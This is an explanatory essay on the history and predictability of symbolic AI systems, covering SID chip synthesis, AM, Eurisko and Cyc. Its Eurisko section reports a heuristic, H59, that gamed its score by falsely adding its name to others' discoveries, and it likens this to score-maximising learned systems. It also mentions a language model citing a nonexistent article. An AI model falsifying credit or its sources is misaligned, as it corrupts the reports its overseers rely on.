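A program can keep rewriting a circuit forever even if every rule preserves the circuit's function. For example, "A and (B or C)" always has the same value as "(A and B) or (A and C)". If one rule rewrote the first form as the second, and another did the reverse, the program would alternate between them forever. Rule writers can prevent this by allowing a change only if it reduces some measure, such as the number of gates.

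The circuit's speed was hard to predict, partly because signals take longer to travel along longer wires, and the wire lengths weren't known until other programs had placed and connected the cells. SID's choice of cells affected both steps. SID therefore used estimated wire delays in a first pass, then adjusted the design in a second pass using delays calculated from the actual wiring. Adding up the average times for synthesis, placement, wiring and delay calculation gives about 10 to 27 hours per chip for a single pass.

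### Sensible rules and a slow adder

When a computer adds two numbers, a carry from one column can affect every column to its left. Fast adders therefore use "carry-lookahead" circuits to work out the carries early. Hooper's group wrote a routine that chose each gate in these circuits to keep delays short. They then wrote rules to simplify logic by merging OR gates. In the adder, these rules merged gates on paths with time to spare, but this sent signals on the slower paths through extra cells and wires.

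The routine and the merging rules were each reasonable, but together they made the adder slower. Hooper and Eck do not report any wrong sums. Within a few weeks, the group corrected the merging rules to account for slow paths. After further work on cells, connections and power, SID produced a 64-bit adder that took 3.2 nanoseconds. The best hand design took 3.3 nanoseconds for only 59 bits, and the logic designers estimated that a 64-bit version would take 3.7.

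This adder is the clearest evidence in Hooper and Eck's article for the often repeated claim that SID surpassed the experts behind its rules. But it is only one component, which the developers had worked on specifically, and the figure of 3.7 nanoseconds was an estimate. Some broader evidence comes from a set of nearly 15 rules for rearranging connections, which reduced path delays by about 10% on all the chips, including the parts people had designed by hand. Hooper and Eck do not compare any complete chip from SID with a hand-designed version, however, so their results don't show how often SID beat the experts overall.

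### How much of the processor did SID design?

Hooper and Eck report that 93% of the VAX 9000's gate-level database came from synthesis by SID. Designers entered the other 7% directly as cells. The 93% figure is commonly quoted, but Hooper and Eck warn that it does not accurately measure SID's share of the work, because the designers' drawings were often already quite similar to the finished gates.

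They preferred to compare the sizes of the design files before and after synthesis. The output was on average 4.3 times as large as the designers' input, so they credited the designers with 1/4.3, or 23%, of the logic design work and SID with 77%. This is also a rough measure, since the size of a file doesn't show how hard its contents were to devise. The designers' 23% included specifying all the data paths and control logic, which is much of what DAA was meant to automate.

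Hooper and Eck used the same division to compare error rates. Besides SID's 13 bugs, the simulator found about 500 that designers had introduced, and an early hardware version of the machine revealed another 41. They calculated that people made about one error per 200 gates and SID about one per 20,000. The comparison is biased in SID's favour, because the designers had to decide what each part should do, while SID mostly had to preserve those decisions. Still, 13 bugs in nearly 384,000 rule applications is good evidence that checked local replacements are reliable. SID also caused no violations of the electrical rules, while manual changes caused a few.

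### Why designers distrusted SID

Many logic designers doubted that SID could match their own work. Some never tried it, and others went back to designing by hand after early problems or because of tight schedules. Most kept using it until the results were acceptable, and their suggestions became new rules. Hooper and Eck do not say how many designers were in each group. SID depended on people to improve its rules, unlike Eurisko, which could rewrite its own.

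Some of SID's early problems gave designers good reason to doubt it. If nobody had specified a time limit for a path, SID treated the path's speed as unimportant and often made it too slow, so someone had to add the limit and run the program again. SID also used a single worst-case delay for each gate, although switching on and switching off can take different amounts of time. As a result, it detected timing problems that did not exist, and duplicated logic and increased power to fix them.

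In both cases, the rules worked as written. A person who knew how SID calculated delays could have predicted that it would waste some power, but would have struggled to say where on a chip with about 8,000 gates it would do so.

According to one popular account, logic designers ended the use of SID after the VAX 9000 project. Hooper and Eck's article neither confirms nor refutes this. In 1990, they still expected the VAX 9000's successors to benefit most from their work.

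## Eurisko, a symbolic system that rewrote its own rules

People wrote all the rules in R1 and SID, so an engineer with an up-to-date copy at least knew which rules the program would apply. Eurisko could write, change and delete its own rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 and spent the next six years developing it. Its rules were explicit symbols that a person could read, as in any other symbolic system. But someone who read them in the evening could not be sure what Eurisko would do overnight, because it might change them while it ran.

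### AM and the rediscovery of arithmetic

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that searched for interesting ideas in mathematics and was the subject of Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976). AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as union and intersection. Each concept was a record with slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, and many of the slots were empty at first.

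AM used about 250 heuristics to propose what to do next. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) explains that they interacted through an agenda, a list of small tasks ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. One task might be to generalise the concept of prime numbers, because primes had turned out to be useful. AM took the task at the top of the list and applied the relevant heuristics, which could fill in slots, define new concepts or add more tasks.

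One heuristic described in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) is that if a function takes two things of the same kind, it is worth studying what happens when both are the same thing. Applying it to multiplication gives squaring, and applying it to addition gives doubling. Applying it to intersection leads to the observation that the intersection of a set with itself is the same set.

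In one run of about an hour, AM defined 200 new concepts, and about half were reasonable mathematics. They included the natural numbers, addition, factoring and prime numbers. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation, though it did not try to prove its conjectures.

Lenat later warned against reading much into AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM's starting concepts included the "bag", a collection that can contain the same item more than once, which is a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic functions.

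### Why AM worked, and why it ran dry

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) attributes AM's success to the way it stored definitions. Each definition was a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The code for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. By replacing "set" with "list" throughout, AM could define a list of lists. It then searched for examples to test whether the new concept was interesting.

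LISP can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change to the code for one useful idea often produced another. But as AM built new concepts out of its earlier discoveries, their definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. AM's heuristics also suited set theory better than the fields it had moved into, and did not steer it away from concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

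Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. They used it as an example of a wider problem in AI, that researchers built large programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others little to build on.

Lenat and John Seely Brown published a reply that year, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, which developed the explanation based on LISP. The explanation is plausible and concedes a good deal, because it attributes much of AM's success to the choice of programming language. But it was an interpretation after the fact, and testing it would have required running AM without some of its heuristics, or with its definitions in a less suitable language. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of this kind. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987)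 gives Lenat more credit, observing that few AI researchers returned to explain a program's problems once it had become famous.

### Rules that work on rules

When AM ran out of good heuristics, Lenat first tried letting heuristics modify one another, as they had modified mathematical concepts. The results were terrible because almost any small change made a heuristic useless or harmful. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of LISP, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some blocks were more than a page long.

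Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of slots. A typical heuristic had one slot for a quick test of whether it might be relevant, another for a slower, more careful test, and others for what to compute, what to conjecture and what to print. The average block of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics again.

Other slots recorded who or what had created the heuristic, how often it had succeeded, and its "Worth", a score of up to 1,000. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as all its other concepts, so a heuristic could apply to any heuristic, including itself. For example, one heuristic proposed looking for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just took up a lot of time. The heuristic itself fitted this description, so Eurisko applied it to itself and produced several narrower versions.

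Eurisko could also learn from bad changes. It once generalised a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing "and" with "or" in the heuristic's quick test. The new version passed this test much more often but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it, then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It tried them out and kept two, one of which was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

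Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its central control code, which chose what to work on. He reports that its attempts always caused bugs.

### The Traveller fleets

In the summer of 1981, Lenat entered Eurisko in a national tournament for a war game based on the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. The better-designed fleet usually won regardless of tactics. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which makes about 10^50 possible designs, too many for any program to try.

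Lenat added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand to describe the game, and gave it a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design rules, tested them in further battles, and used the successful ones to guide later changes. One general rule was that a feature's best value was usually close to, but not at, the allowed extreme.

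Most of Eurisko's opponents had about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left 15 enemy ships against 81 of Eurisko's. After four exchanges, one enemy ship remained against 46 of Eurisko's, and the fifth exchange destroyed it.

Some of the fleet's oddest features exploited details of the rules:

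- A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 would fall to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough.
- One tiny ship was so agile that normal enemy ships could not hit it. If Eurisko was losing, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would in effect start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

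The fleet won the tournament. The organisers then banned repairs, which made the tiny ship almost worthless. Many of Eurisko's specific design rules no longer applied, but most of the general ones still did. In 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour. Someone who had studied the general rules might have expected another lopsided fleet, but could not easily have guessed that it would be the opposite of the first.

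Eurisko checked its designs against the rules of the game before simulating them, so its entry was predictably legal, but even the people who had written the rules could not predict what it would look like. They had made a detailed mathematical model of the game and concluded that the best design was about 20 huge ships.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and Eurisko 40%. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and roughly every 12 hours Lenat removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded ones he liked. It is unclear who recognised the value of the tiny ship. Lenat and colleagues say that he noticed it one morning and made sure to include it because Eurisko had undervalued it. In his 1983 paper, Lenat says only that the discovery became a design rule. Eurisko found most of the loopholes, but the victories do not show what it could have achieved unsupervised.

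The wiki of the online forum LessWrong says that after the second victory, the organisers threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered again, and he agreed not to. It adds that the need to enter so many concepts for each new subject led him to start Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense.

### Three-dimensional circuits

Lenat next worked with William Sutherland and James Gibbons, using Eurisko to look for new electronic components. Gibbons, an electronics expert at Stanford, had helped develop a way to stack several layers of circuitry on one chip. Hardly anyone had experience designing for such chips, so there were no expert rules to copy.

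Eurisko represented a component as an arrangement of equal-sized tiles. Each tile was one of two kinds of treated silicon, called n and p, or untreated "channel" silicon, metal or insulator. A channel tile between two n tiles connects them when a metal tile above or below the channel has a high voltage, while a channel tile between two p tiles connects them when the voltage is low.

Lenat and colleagues first had Eurisko try arrangements without guidance. It took 0.9 seconds for each one, and about one in 10,000 was valuable. They then let it use general heuristics from its work on other subjects. Each design now took about 30 seconds, but one in ten was valuable. These figures imply that the average wait for a valuable design fell from two and a half hours to five minutes. (The same paper also puts the success rate of the unguided search below one in a billion, so the size of the improvement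 is uncertain.)

Six of the first twelve designs were valuable, and all six came from a heuristic that made things more symmetrical. Gibbons had already invented one of them independently, but the most important was new. It has a channel tile in the centre, n tiles on two opposite sides, p tiles on the other two, and metal tiles above and below. A high voltage on either metal tile connects the n tiles, and a low voltage on either connects the p tiles. The component therefore computes two logical functions at once, OR and NAND ("not both").

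The researchers had not expected this to be possible, but anyone can check the design by working through the four combinations of high and low voltage. Gibbons made the component in his laboratory in April 1982.

### How a heuristic took credit for other heuristics' work

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team read it and could not at first see why it was so good. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

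This worked because credit depended on a record that heuristics could edit. Suppose one heuristic makes ten valuable conjectures and another makes five. If H59 adds its name to all of them, the record lists it as a discoverer of 15, more than either of the heuristics that made them. Heuristics routinely edited slots, and nothing in Eurisko distinguished a true entry in this slot from a false one.

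A new rule against false credit would not have been reliable, because Eurisko's heuristics could change any of its code, including that rule. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This made one aspect of Eurisko's behaviour predictable again, but it did not ensure that a high score always reflected useful work. Learned systems trained to maximise a score have the same problem.

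Someone who knew that heuristics could edit the record might have predicted that one would eventually exploit this, but predicting which one, or when, would have been much harder. Even afterwards, reading H59 was not enough to explain its score. With R1, by contrast, engineers could usually trace a mistake to a particular rule.

Other failures also resulted from Eurisko's power to change itself:

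- A new heuristic stated that all heuristics created by the program were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.
- Eurisko reported that one of its circuits could store a bit of information. The researchers built a model out of bathroom tiles and found that it could not. While modifying its own code, Eurisko had introduced a bug that made it treat the two ends of the circuit as joined with a half twist, like a Möbius strip. A circuit with that shape really would have stored a bit.
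- Eurisko learned that one LISP test for whether two things are equal was faster than another, and began substituting it in its own code. The faster test is stricter, so most of these changes caused errors, although a few were improvements.

### The recovered source code

For decades, other researchers could not check these accounts against the programs, because Lenat said he had not kept copies. The code came to light in November 2023, a few months after his death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes searching for file names mentioned in the thesis on AM and finding them in an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password during his lifetime.

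Another programmer, known as seveno4, has since run Eurisko almost unchanged, on a revived version of the LISP system Lenat wrote it for. seveno4's *EURISKO* provides the code and instructions for running it, but no findings about what it discovers. White_Flame has published AM's code too, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, but does not report running it.

With working copies, researchers could do the experiments that Dietterich found missing, such as removing AM's heuristics one at a time to see which discoveries depend on them. They could also measure how often Eurisko produces heuristics like H59. They would find it harder to establish how much of the Traveller fleets was Eurisko's own work, because a new run would not include the changes Lenat made each morning.

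## Cyc and the attempt to encode common sense

An expert system asked about something outside its field usually answers anyway. Lenat's standard example was a program for diagnosing skin diseases. If a user describes a rusty car and truthfully answers that it has reddish spots, the program concludes that the car has measles, because its rules link spots to diseases and none of them requires the patient to be alive.

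In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that would prevent such answers. The project began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved to a new company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s.

A person can follow any of Cyc's arguments step by step and see which assertions it used. Predicting its answers is much harder, because they depend on millions of assertions, the context of the question and how long the program is allowed to search.

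### The doctor's question

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd set out the plan for the project in *CYC* (1985). They quoted John McCarthy's description of brittle programs as hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended, and usually unable to recognise their own limits. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik made the same observation in *Expert Systems* (1986) about programs such as MYCIN, which often contained no statement of where their knowledge stopped.

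The 1985 plan for Cyc uses a medical rule to illustrate the problem: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has X. The rule fails if the patient lies or misunderstands. The builders could list the conditions that people lie about, but they would probably miss some and would have to revise the list as attitudes changed.

People overlook the problem because they already know what doctors, patients and questions are, whereas the program has only the symbols. Lenat and his co-authors pointed out that the rule might as well read "if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, conclude F002(B, C)". The program would behave in exactly the same way after this renaming, a property called renaming invariance.

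Cyc was meant to solve this by connecting each term to general knowledge. The person who enters the rule tells Cyc that asking a question in an interview is a kind of query. The knowledge base already records that a query is a form of two-way communication and involves remembering, and it lists what these require. The listener has to understand the message, the speaker has to want to convey it, and memories have to be accurate. By negating these requirements, Cyc could work out six exceptions to the medical rule:

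- The patient didn't understand the question.
- The doctor didn't really want to ask it.
- The doctor misunderstood the reply.
- The patient didn't want to give the true answer.
- The patient misremembered.
- The doctor misremembered what the answer meant.

Nobody had to think of these exceptions while writing the medical rule, and the same knowledge would yield similar ones for a rule about police interviews. This example illustrated the design but did not test it on real cases. It also does not show which exception applies to a particular patient.

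### Is the parent smiling?

Cyc first stored its knowledge in frames, much as Eurisko did. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) explains that frames were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what someone believes or about other statements. The team therefore developed CycL, a language based on formal logic. Typical assertions are that people have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

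Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an everyday example. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models.) A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The answer requires six assertions:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. If you see something happen, you know who did it and what they did.
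4. Taking your first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. It makes you happy to find out that someone you love has accomplished something significant.
6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

The first two assertions imply that the parent loves the daughter, and the third implies that the parent knows she is walking. She has never walked before, so the fourth implies that she has accomplished something significant. The fifth then implies that the parent is happy, and the sixth that the parent is smiling. The program reaches this conclusion by assuming that the parent is *not* smiling and combining assertions two at a time until it finds a contradiction.

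The argument in this example has a gap. The third assertion implies that the parent knows the daughter is walking, but not that the parent knows she has never walked before. A parent who had been away for a month might not realise that this was the first time. The argument therefore needs another assertion, perhaps that parents usually know what their young children can do. People supply such assumptions so easily that they are hard to notice, which makes common sense laborious to write down.

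The example also shows how far the assertions generalise. The same argument works for a son saying his first word once somebody has added that sons are children and that first words are accomplishments, and a reader can see exactly which assertions are missing.

Nearly all the assertions are true only by default. Some parents don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof, and they warn that long chains of such steps can go wrong. They report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were a default that held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Many steps are more certain than that, but a reader who finds each one plausible could still trust the conclusion too much.

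### One rule instead of a hundred million

Cyc's builders, who called themselves ontologists, looked for knowledge that writers leave out. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. An ontologist would record this knowledge, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

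One general rule can replace millions of specific ones. Telling Cyc separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, would take on the order of 100 million rules. The ontologists instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other. When someone adds a newly discovered species in the right place, the rule separates it from thousands of others, and anyone can predict that it will.

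Generalising too far causes errors. "Different horses don't share a leg" can become "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but not "different objects share nothing", because two objects can have the same owner or country of origin. Yuxi Liu's critical history *Cyc* (2025) recounts a mistake of this kind, in which Cyc concluded that a melted bronze statue would still be a statue. It had an assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but none that a statue has to keep its shape. The ontologists could easily explain the error afterwards, but to prevent it they would have had to think of melting statues while writing about metals.

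### Contexts that disagree

At first the team put all its assertions into one pool and tried to make each of them true regardless of context. This was difficult because even simple facts depend on circumstances. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, but there are exceptions, such as total darkness and heart surgery.

Cyc now places every assertion in one or more contexts, also called microtheories. Each context has its own assumptions, such as a date, a place or a set of beliefs. In the *Star Wars* context, Cyc can name several Jedi, and in the real-world context it can answer that there are none. The two answers don't conflict because no context contains both. Lenat and Marcus report about 10,000 named contexts.

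Contexts inherit from more general ones. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, inherits from those for hockey, Canadian sports and the real world. Cyc can also carry an assertion from one context to another, but it must add any assumption the two don't share. "You can see people's noses" becomes "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses".

This makes large contradictions harmless, but it also makes answers depend on which microtheory a question is asked in and where somebody filed the relevant facts. Liu quotes a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a version for academics, which found that a trained ontologist could easily take several minutes to choose the right microtheory.

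### Arguments for and against

Defaults can also conflict within a context, as they do in semantic networks with exceptions. Cyc originally gave each assertion a numerical certainty factor, as MYCIN did. Lenat writes that this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because they began adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another.

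Cyc instead collects arguments for and against each possible answer, then applies further rules to decide which arguments to prefer. Lenat and Marcus imagine a Spaniard called Fred who lives in the city of Vitoria. Suppose that most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque. There are three arguments:

| Argument | Conclusion about Fred's home |
|---|---|
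| Fred is a Spaniard | He mainly speaks Spanish |
| Fred lives in Vitoria | He mainly speaks Basque |
| Few people in the world speak Basque | He doesn't speak Basque |

Cyc chooses the second argument because it is the most specific. A person who knows all three arguments and Cyc's preference for specific ones can predict this choice. But specificity doesn't settle a case like the Nixon diamond, where the answer depends on Cyc's other preferences. And in a knowledge base with millions of assertions, nobody can be sure they have found all the arguments.

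### More than 1,100 specialised reasoners

CycL can express almost anything people say, but there is no known general method for reasoning quickly in such a rich language. Description logics deal with this problem by restricting the language. Cyc's builders kept the language and gave up completeness, so Cyc may fail to find a conclusion that follows from its assertions.

To make Cyc faster, its developers stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote specialised reasoners for them. Cyc had 20 reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations that form chains, such as being located in something. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, it looks up the result in a table prepared in advance instead of going from city to state to country to planet. Another solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. The most efficient reasoner that can make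 progress takes a step, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat wrote in a footnote to the 2023 paper that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

The arrangement works, but it makes Cyc's behaviour harder to predict. The assertions determine which answers Cyc can justify, but whether it finds one depends on the available reasoners and the time limit. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts what shortcuts they used, and often wrote another reasoner. Cyc could therefore fail to answer a question one year and answer it the next, even if nobody had changed the relevant assertions.

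### The plan and the forecasts

The 1985 plan was to encode by hand 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense a reader needs to understand them. Between 1988 and 1993, a larger staff would add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing similar ones. An entry on tigers, for example, could start as a copy of the entry on lions. Lenat and his co-authors estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph a day.

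They also expected to need less new common-sense knowledge over time. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new concepts. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to one new concept for every ten articles, and said it would be an interesting finding in itself if it did not. The team later concentrated on knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, so this forecast never had a clear test.

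By 1995 the hand-written knowledge was meant to "prime the pump". Lenat argued that a program can learn only at the edge of what it already knows. He expected that once Cyc had about a million assertions, it would know enough to start acquiring more by reading and by machine learning in the mid-1990s.

The next table shows how the knowledge base grew. The 1995 figures come from Lenat's article and the later ones from Liu, who collected them from talks, interviews and company documents.

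| Year | Assertions | Expectation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | Great progress in reading and learning within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from internet volunteers |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump is 95% primed |
| About 2022 | 30 million | |

Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work by 1995 and 2,000 by 2023. At 2,000 working hours a year, that averages about 12 minutes per assertion for the first million and 8 minutes for all 30 million. These averages include programming and other work, so they don't show how long it took to write a typical assertion. Liu estimates that the cost per assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but suggests that this may be because rules for commercial customers are easier to write than common sense. If Cyc's existing knowledge had made new knowledge as easy to acquire as Lenat hoped,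 the cost should have fallen much further.

Hiring more people didn't solve the problem. Cycorp found that larger teams usually got less done in total, because their work became less coherent.

### Uses and tests

In 1995 Lenat described working prototypes that combined several databases or looked for errors in them, such as employees recorded as hired before they were born. Work on most of the other applications in his article had not yet begun.

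The best-documented later uses both involved searching for information:

- **The Terrorism Knowledge Base (2004–2008)** held more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, groups and attacks. Liu reports that a lightly trained specialist could add up to 100 an hour. Facts such as the year someone founded a group are evidently much quicker to enter than common sense.
- **The Cleveland Clinic** used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives the example of a doctor asking for patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window, a procedure that drains fluid from around the heart. The system was supposed to show the chain of reasoning that led to each patient.

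Lenat later said that the clinic's project required about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. If that figure is accurate, it is good evidence that general knowledge can be reused in a new field, though it doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

According to Liu, Cyc's developers reported in 1994 that it could work out the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006, a system that translated English into CycL and checked the results produced correct sentences about half the time, so people still had to check everything before adding it to Cyc.

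Outsiders had little other evidence by which to judge Cyc. Stanford Magazine noted that scepticism persisted partly because few people had seen Cyc in action, and expected a free version, OpenCyc, to give the public its first chance to judge. But OpenCyc contained only part of the knowledge base, and Cycorp stopped distributing it in 2017. Liu quotes a 2015 article in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had evaluated it privately but never published their results.

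This matters especially for brittleness, the problem Cyc was created to solve. A convincing test would connect an expert system to Cyc and count how many unforeseen cases it then handled better. The 1985 plan proposed measuring Cyc's value in much this way, by how much it improved the programs connected to it. Without published results of this kind, the rusty car example is still a good argument that programs need common sense, but it isn't evidence that Cyc supplied enough of it.

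### Did Cyc fail?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. After four decades, 2,000 person-years and about $200 million, it had never begun to learn by itself, despite repeated predictions that it soon would. Liu also argues that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on ordinary expert-system and database methods, and that nothing suggests its common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over competitors.

Lenat's own papers support the first charge. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could begin to learn by reading. In 2023 he and Marcus wrote that software had sped up the work, but people still checked every assertion by hand before it entered the knowledge base. They also conceded that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough.

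But Liu judges Cyc mainly by whether it reached general intelligence, and the original plan was more modest than that. Most of the bolder promises came later. The plan proposed a shared foundation for other programs, and mentioned having Cyc read articles only as one way to speed up the work if other parts went well. It also warned that the project might fail in some respects. In 1995 Lenat recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had known from the start that success was unlikely.

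The second charge is harder to settle. Lenat and Marcus describe a project in which researchers had found many statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them probably meaningless. Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each link. In one case, a mutation lay next to a gene whose protein could, about ten steps later, interfere with the normal breakdown of bone and lead to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that patients should have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records. This goes well beyond database lookup. But Lenat and Marcus don't report how many such explanations were correct, and much of the knowledge involved was specialist biology.

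On the available evidence, Cyc clearly fell short of its most important forecast. It did show that people can maintain a knowledge base of tens of millions of assertions and still get traceable answers from it, which was far from obvious when R1's maintainers were struggling with 6,200 rules. It is unknown whether Cyc made other programs less brittle.

### What language models might learn from Cyc

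Lenat and Marcus published their paper a month before Lenat's death on 31 August 2023. They argue that language models produce plausible text that isn't necessarily correct, and that the models can't give a reliable account of where an answer came from. In one of their examples, a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising claim, and it cited a journal article that didn't exist. Cyc, by contrast, records every step of an argument and the origin of every fact and rule it used.

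They propose combining Cyc with language models. They don't claim that Cyc could replace these models, which they say respond faster and can talk about almost anything. Cyc could check a model's statements, or generate millions of common-sense statements for its training. A language model could translate ordinary text into CycL, and Cyc would then test whether it could already prove or disprove each new assertion. This would automate the work that had kept Cyc dependent on people. When they tried the translation with GPT-3, an early language model, the result looked impressive at first but contained a basic error. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, but in GPT-3's translation the date, not "you", touched the object.

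Their case for traceable reasoning is strong where somebody has to take responsibility for a decision, as in medicine. If Cyc reaches a wrong conclusion, a person can find and correct the assertion that caused it. But the assertions in a trace can still be false, and Cyc can produce a trace only if somebody has expressed the question in CycL and its reasoners find an argument in time. Their examples of language models' mistakes also date from 2023 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since.

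The later paper *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts much of their diagnosis but instead proposes a simpler reasoner to meet the same requirements. It describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

Cycorp has continued without Lenat, and by late 2024 it was advertising products for hospital operations and supply chains, along with a "knowledge layer" for large companies. The company does not present Cyc as a system that learns by reading when it describes these products.

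In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) propose a broad new knowledge resource to be built by a research community. They write that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose resource, like the 1984 Cyc project, persists in AI.

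## Why these systems generalised predictably, and where they did not

Cyc's answers were hard to predict, even though its arguments were easy to check. The earlier systems were uneven in similar ways. The table below applies the four questions about predictability to all eight cases and shows how much someone with a copy of the rules could have worked out in advance.

| System | Are the conclusions valid? | Which inputs do the rules cover? | Will it find an answer, and at what cost? | What happens outside the covered area? |
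|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist and GPS | Foreseeable, since every step was legal | Foreseeable once somebody had put the problem in the required form | Only for special problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi | GPS could not tell that a problem had no solution |
| Semantic networks | Foreseeable without exceptions; otherwise it depended on the procedure | Foreseeable from the links | Foreseeable for a simple tree, but not for rich definitions | No answer, or a default that did not apply |
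| DENDRAL | The list included the correct structure if the formula and constraints were right | Foreseeable | The length of the list was hard to guess | An empty list, or a normal-looking list of wrong structures |
| MYCIN | Conclusions followed from the rules, but many rules recorded only evidence | Foreseeable from its list of organisms | Mostly foreseeable | It accepted impossible cases |
| R1 | Often foreseeable, but rules could interfere with one another | Hard to foresee, because experts could not list the exceptions | Mostly foreseeable, unless modules were hard to fit | Faulty layouts |
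| SID | Foreseeable for what a circuit computed, apart from a few bugs | Mostly foreseeable | The speed and power use of a chip were hard to foresee | It reproduced designers' mistakes in gates |
| Eurisko | Its fleets were legal, but its records of credit could be false | Not foreseeable, because it rewrote its rules | Not foreseeable | It could mistake its own bugs for discoveries |
| Cyc | People could check each argument, but most steps held only by default | Foreseeable in principle, but there were too many assertions to read | Not foreseeable | Unknown, for lack of published tests |

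Validity is usually the easiest property to predict because it depends on individual steps. If no step can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, no series of steps can either. A person can therefore check each rule once, without knowing which rules the program will use or in what order. The amount of computation depends on the whole run, so predicting it often means working out the actual steps. Coverage depends partly on which inputs users supply.

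R1 is an exception because its running time was easier to predict than its coverage. It needed very little search, but Digital's products kept creating new special cases.

### What a rule with variables covers

A rule with variables stands for every statement you can make by filling in the variables, so nobody has to write those statements separately. The grandparent rule has three variables, so with four names it stands for 4^3 = 64 statements. One of them is "if Ada is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cleo, then Ada is a grandparent of Cleo". With 100 names the rule stands for a million statements, and a 101st name adds another 30,301.

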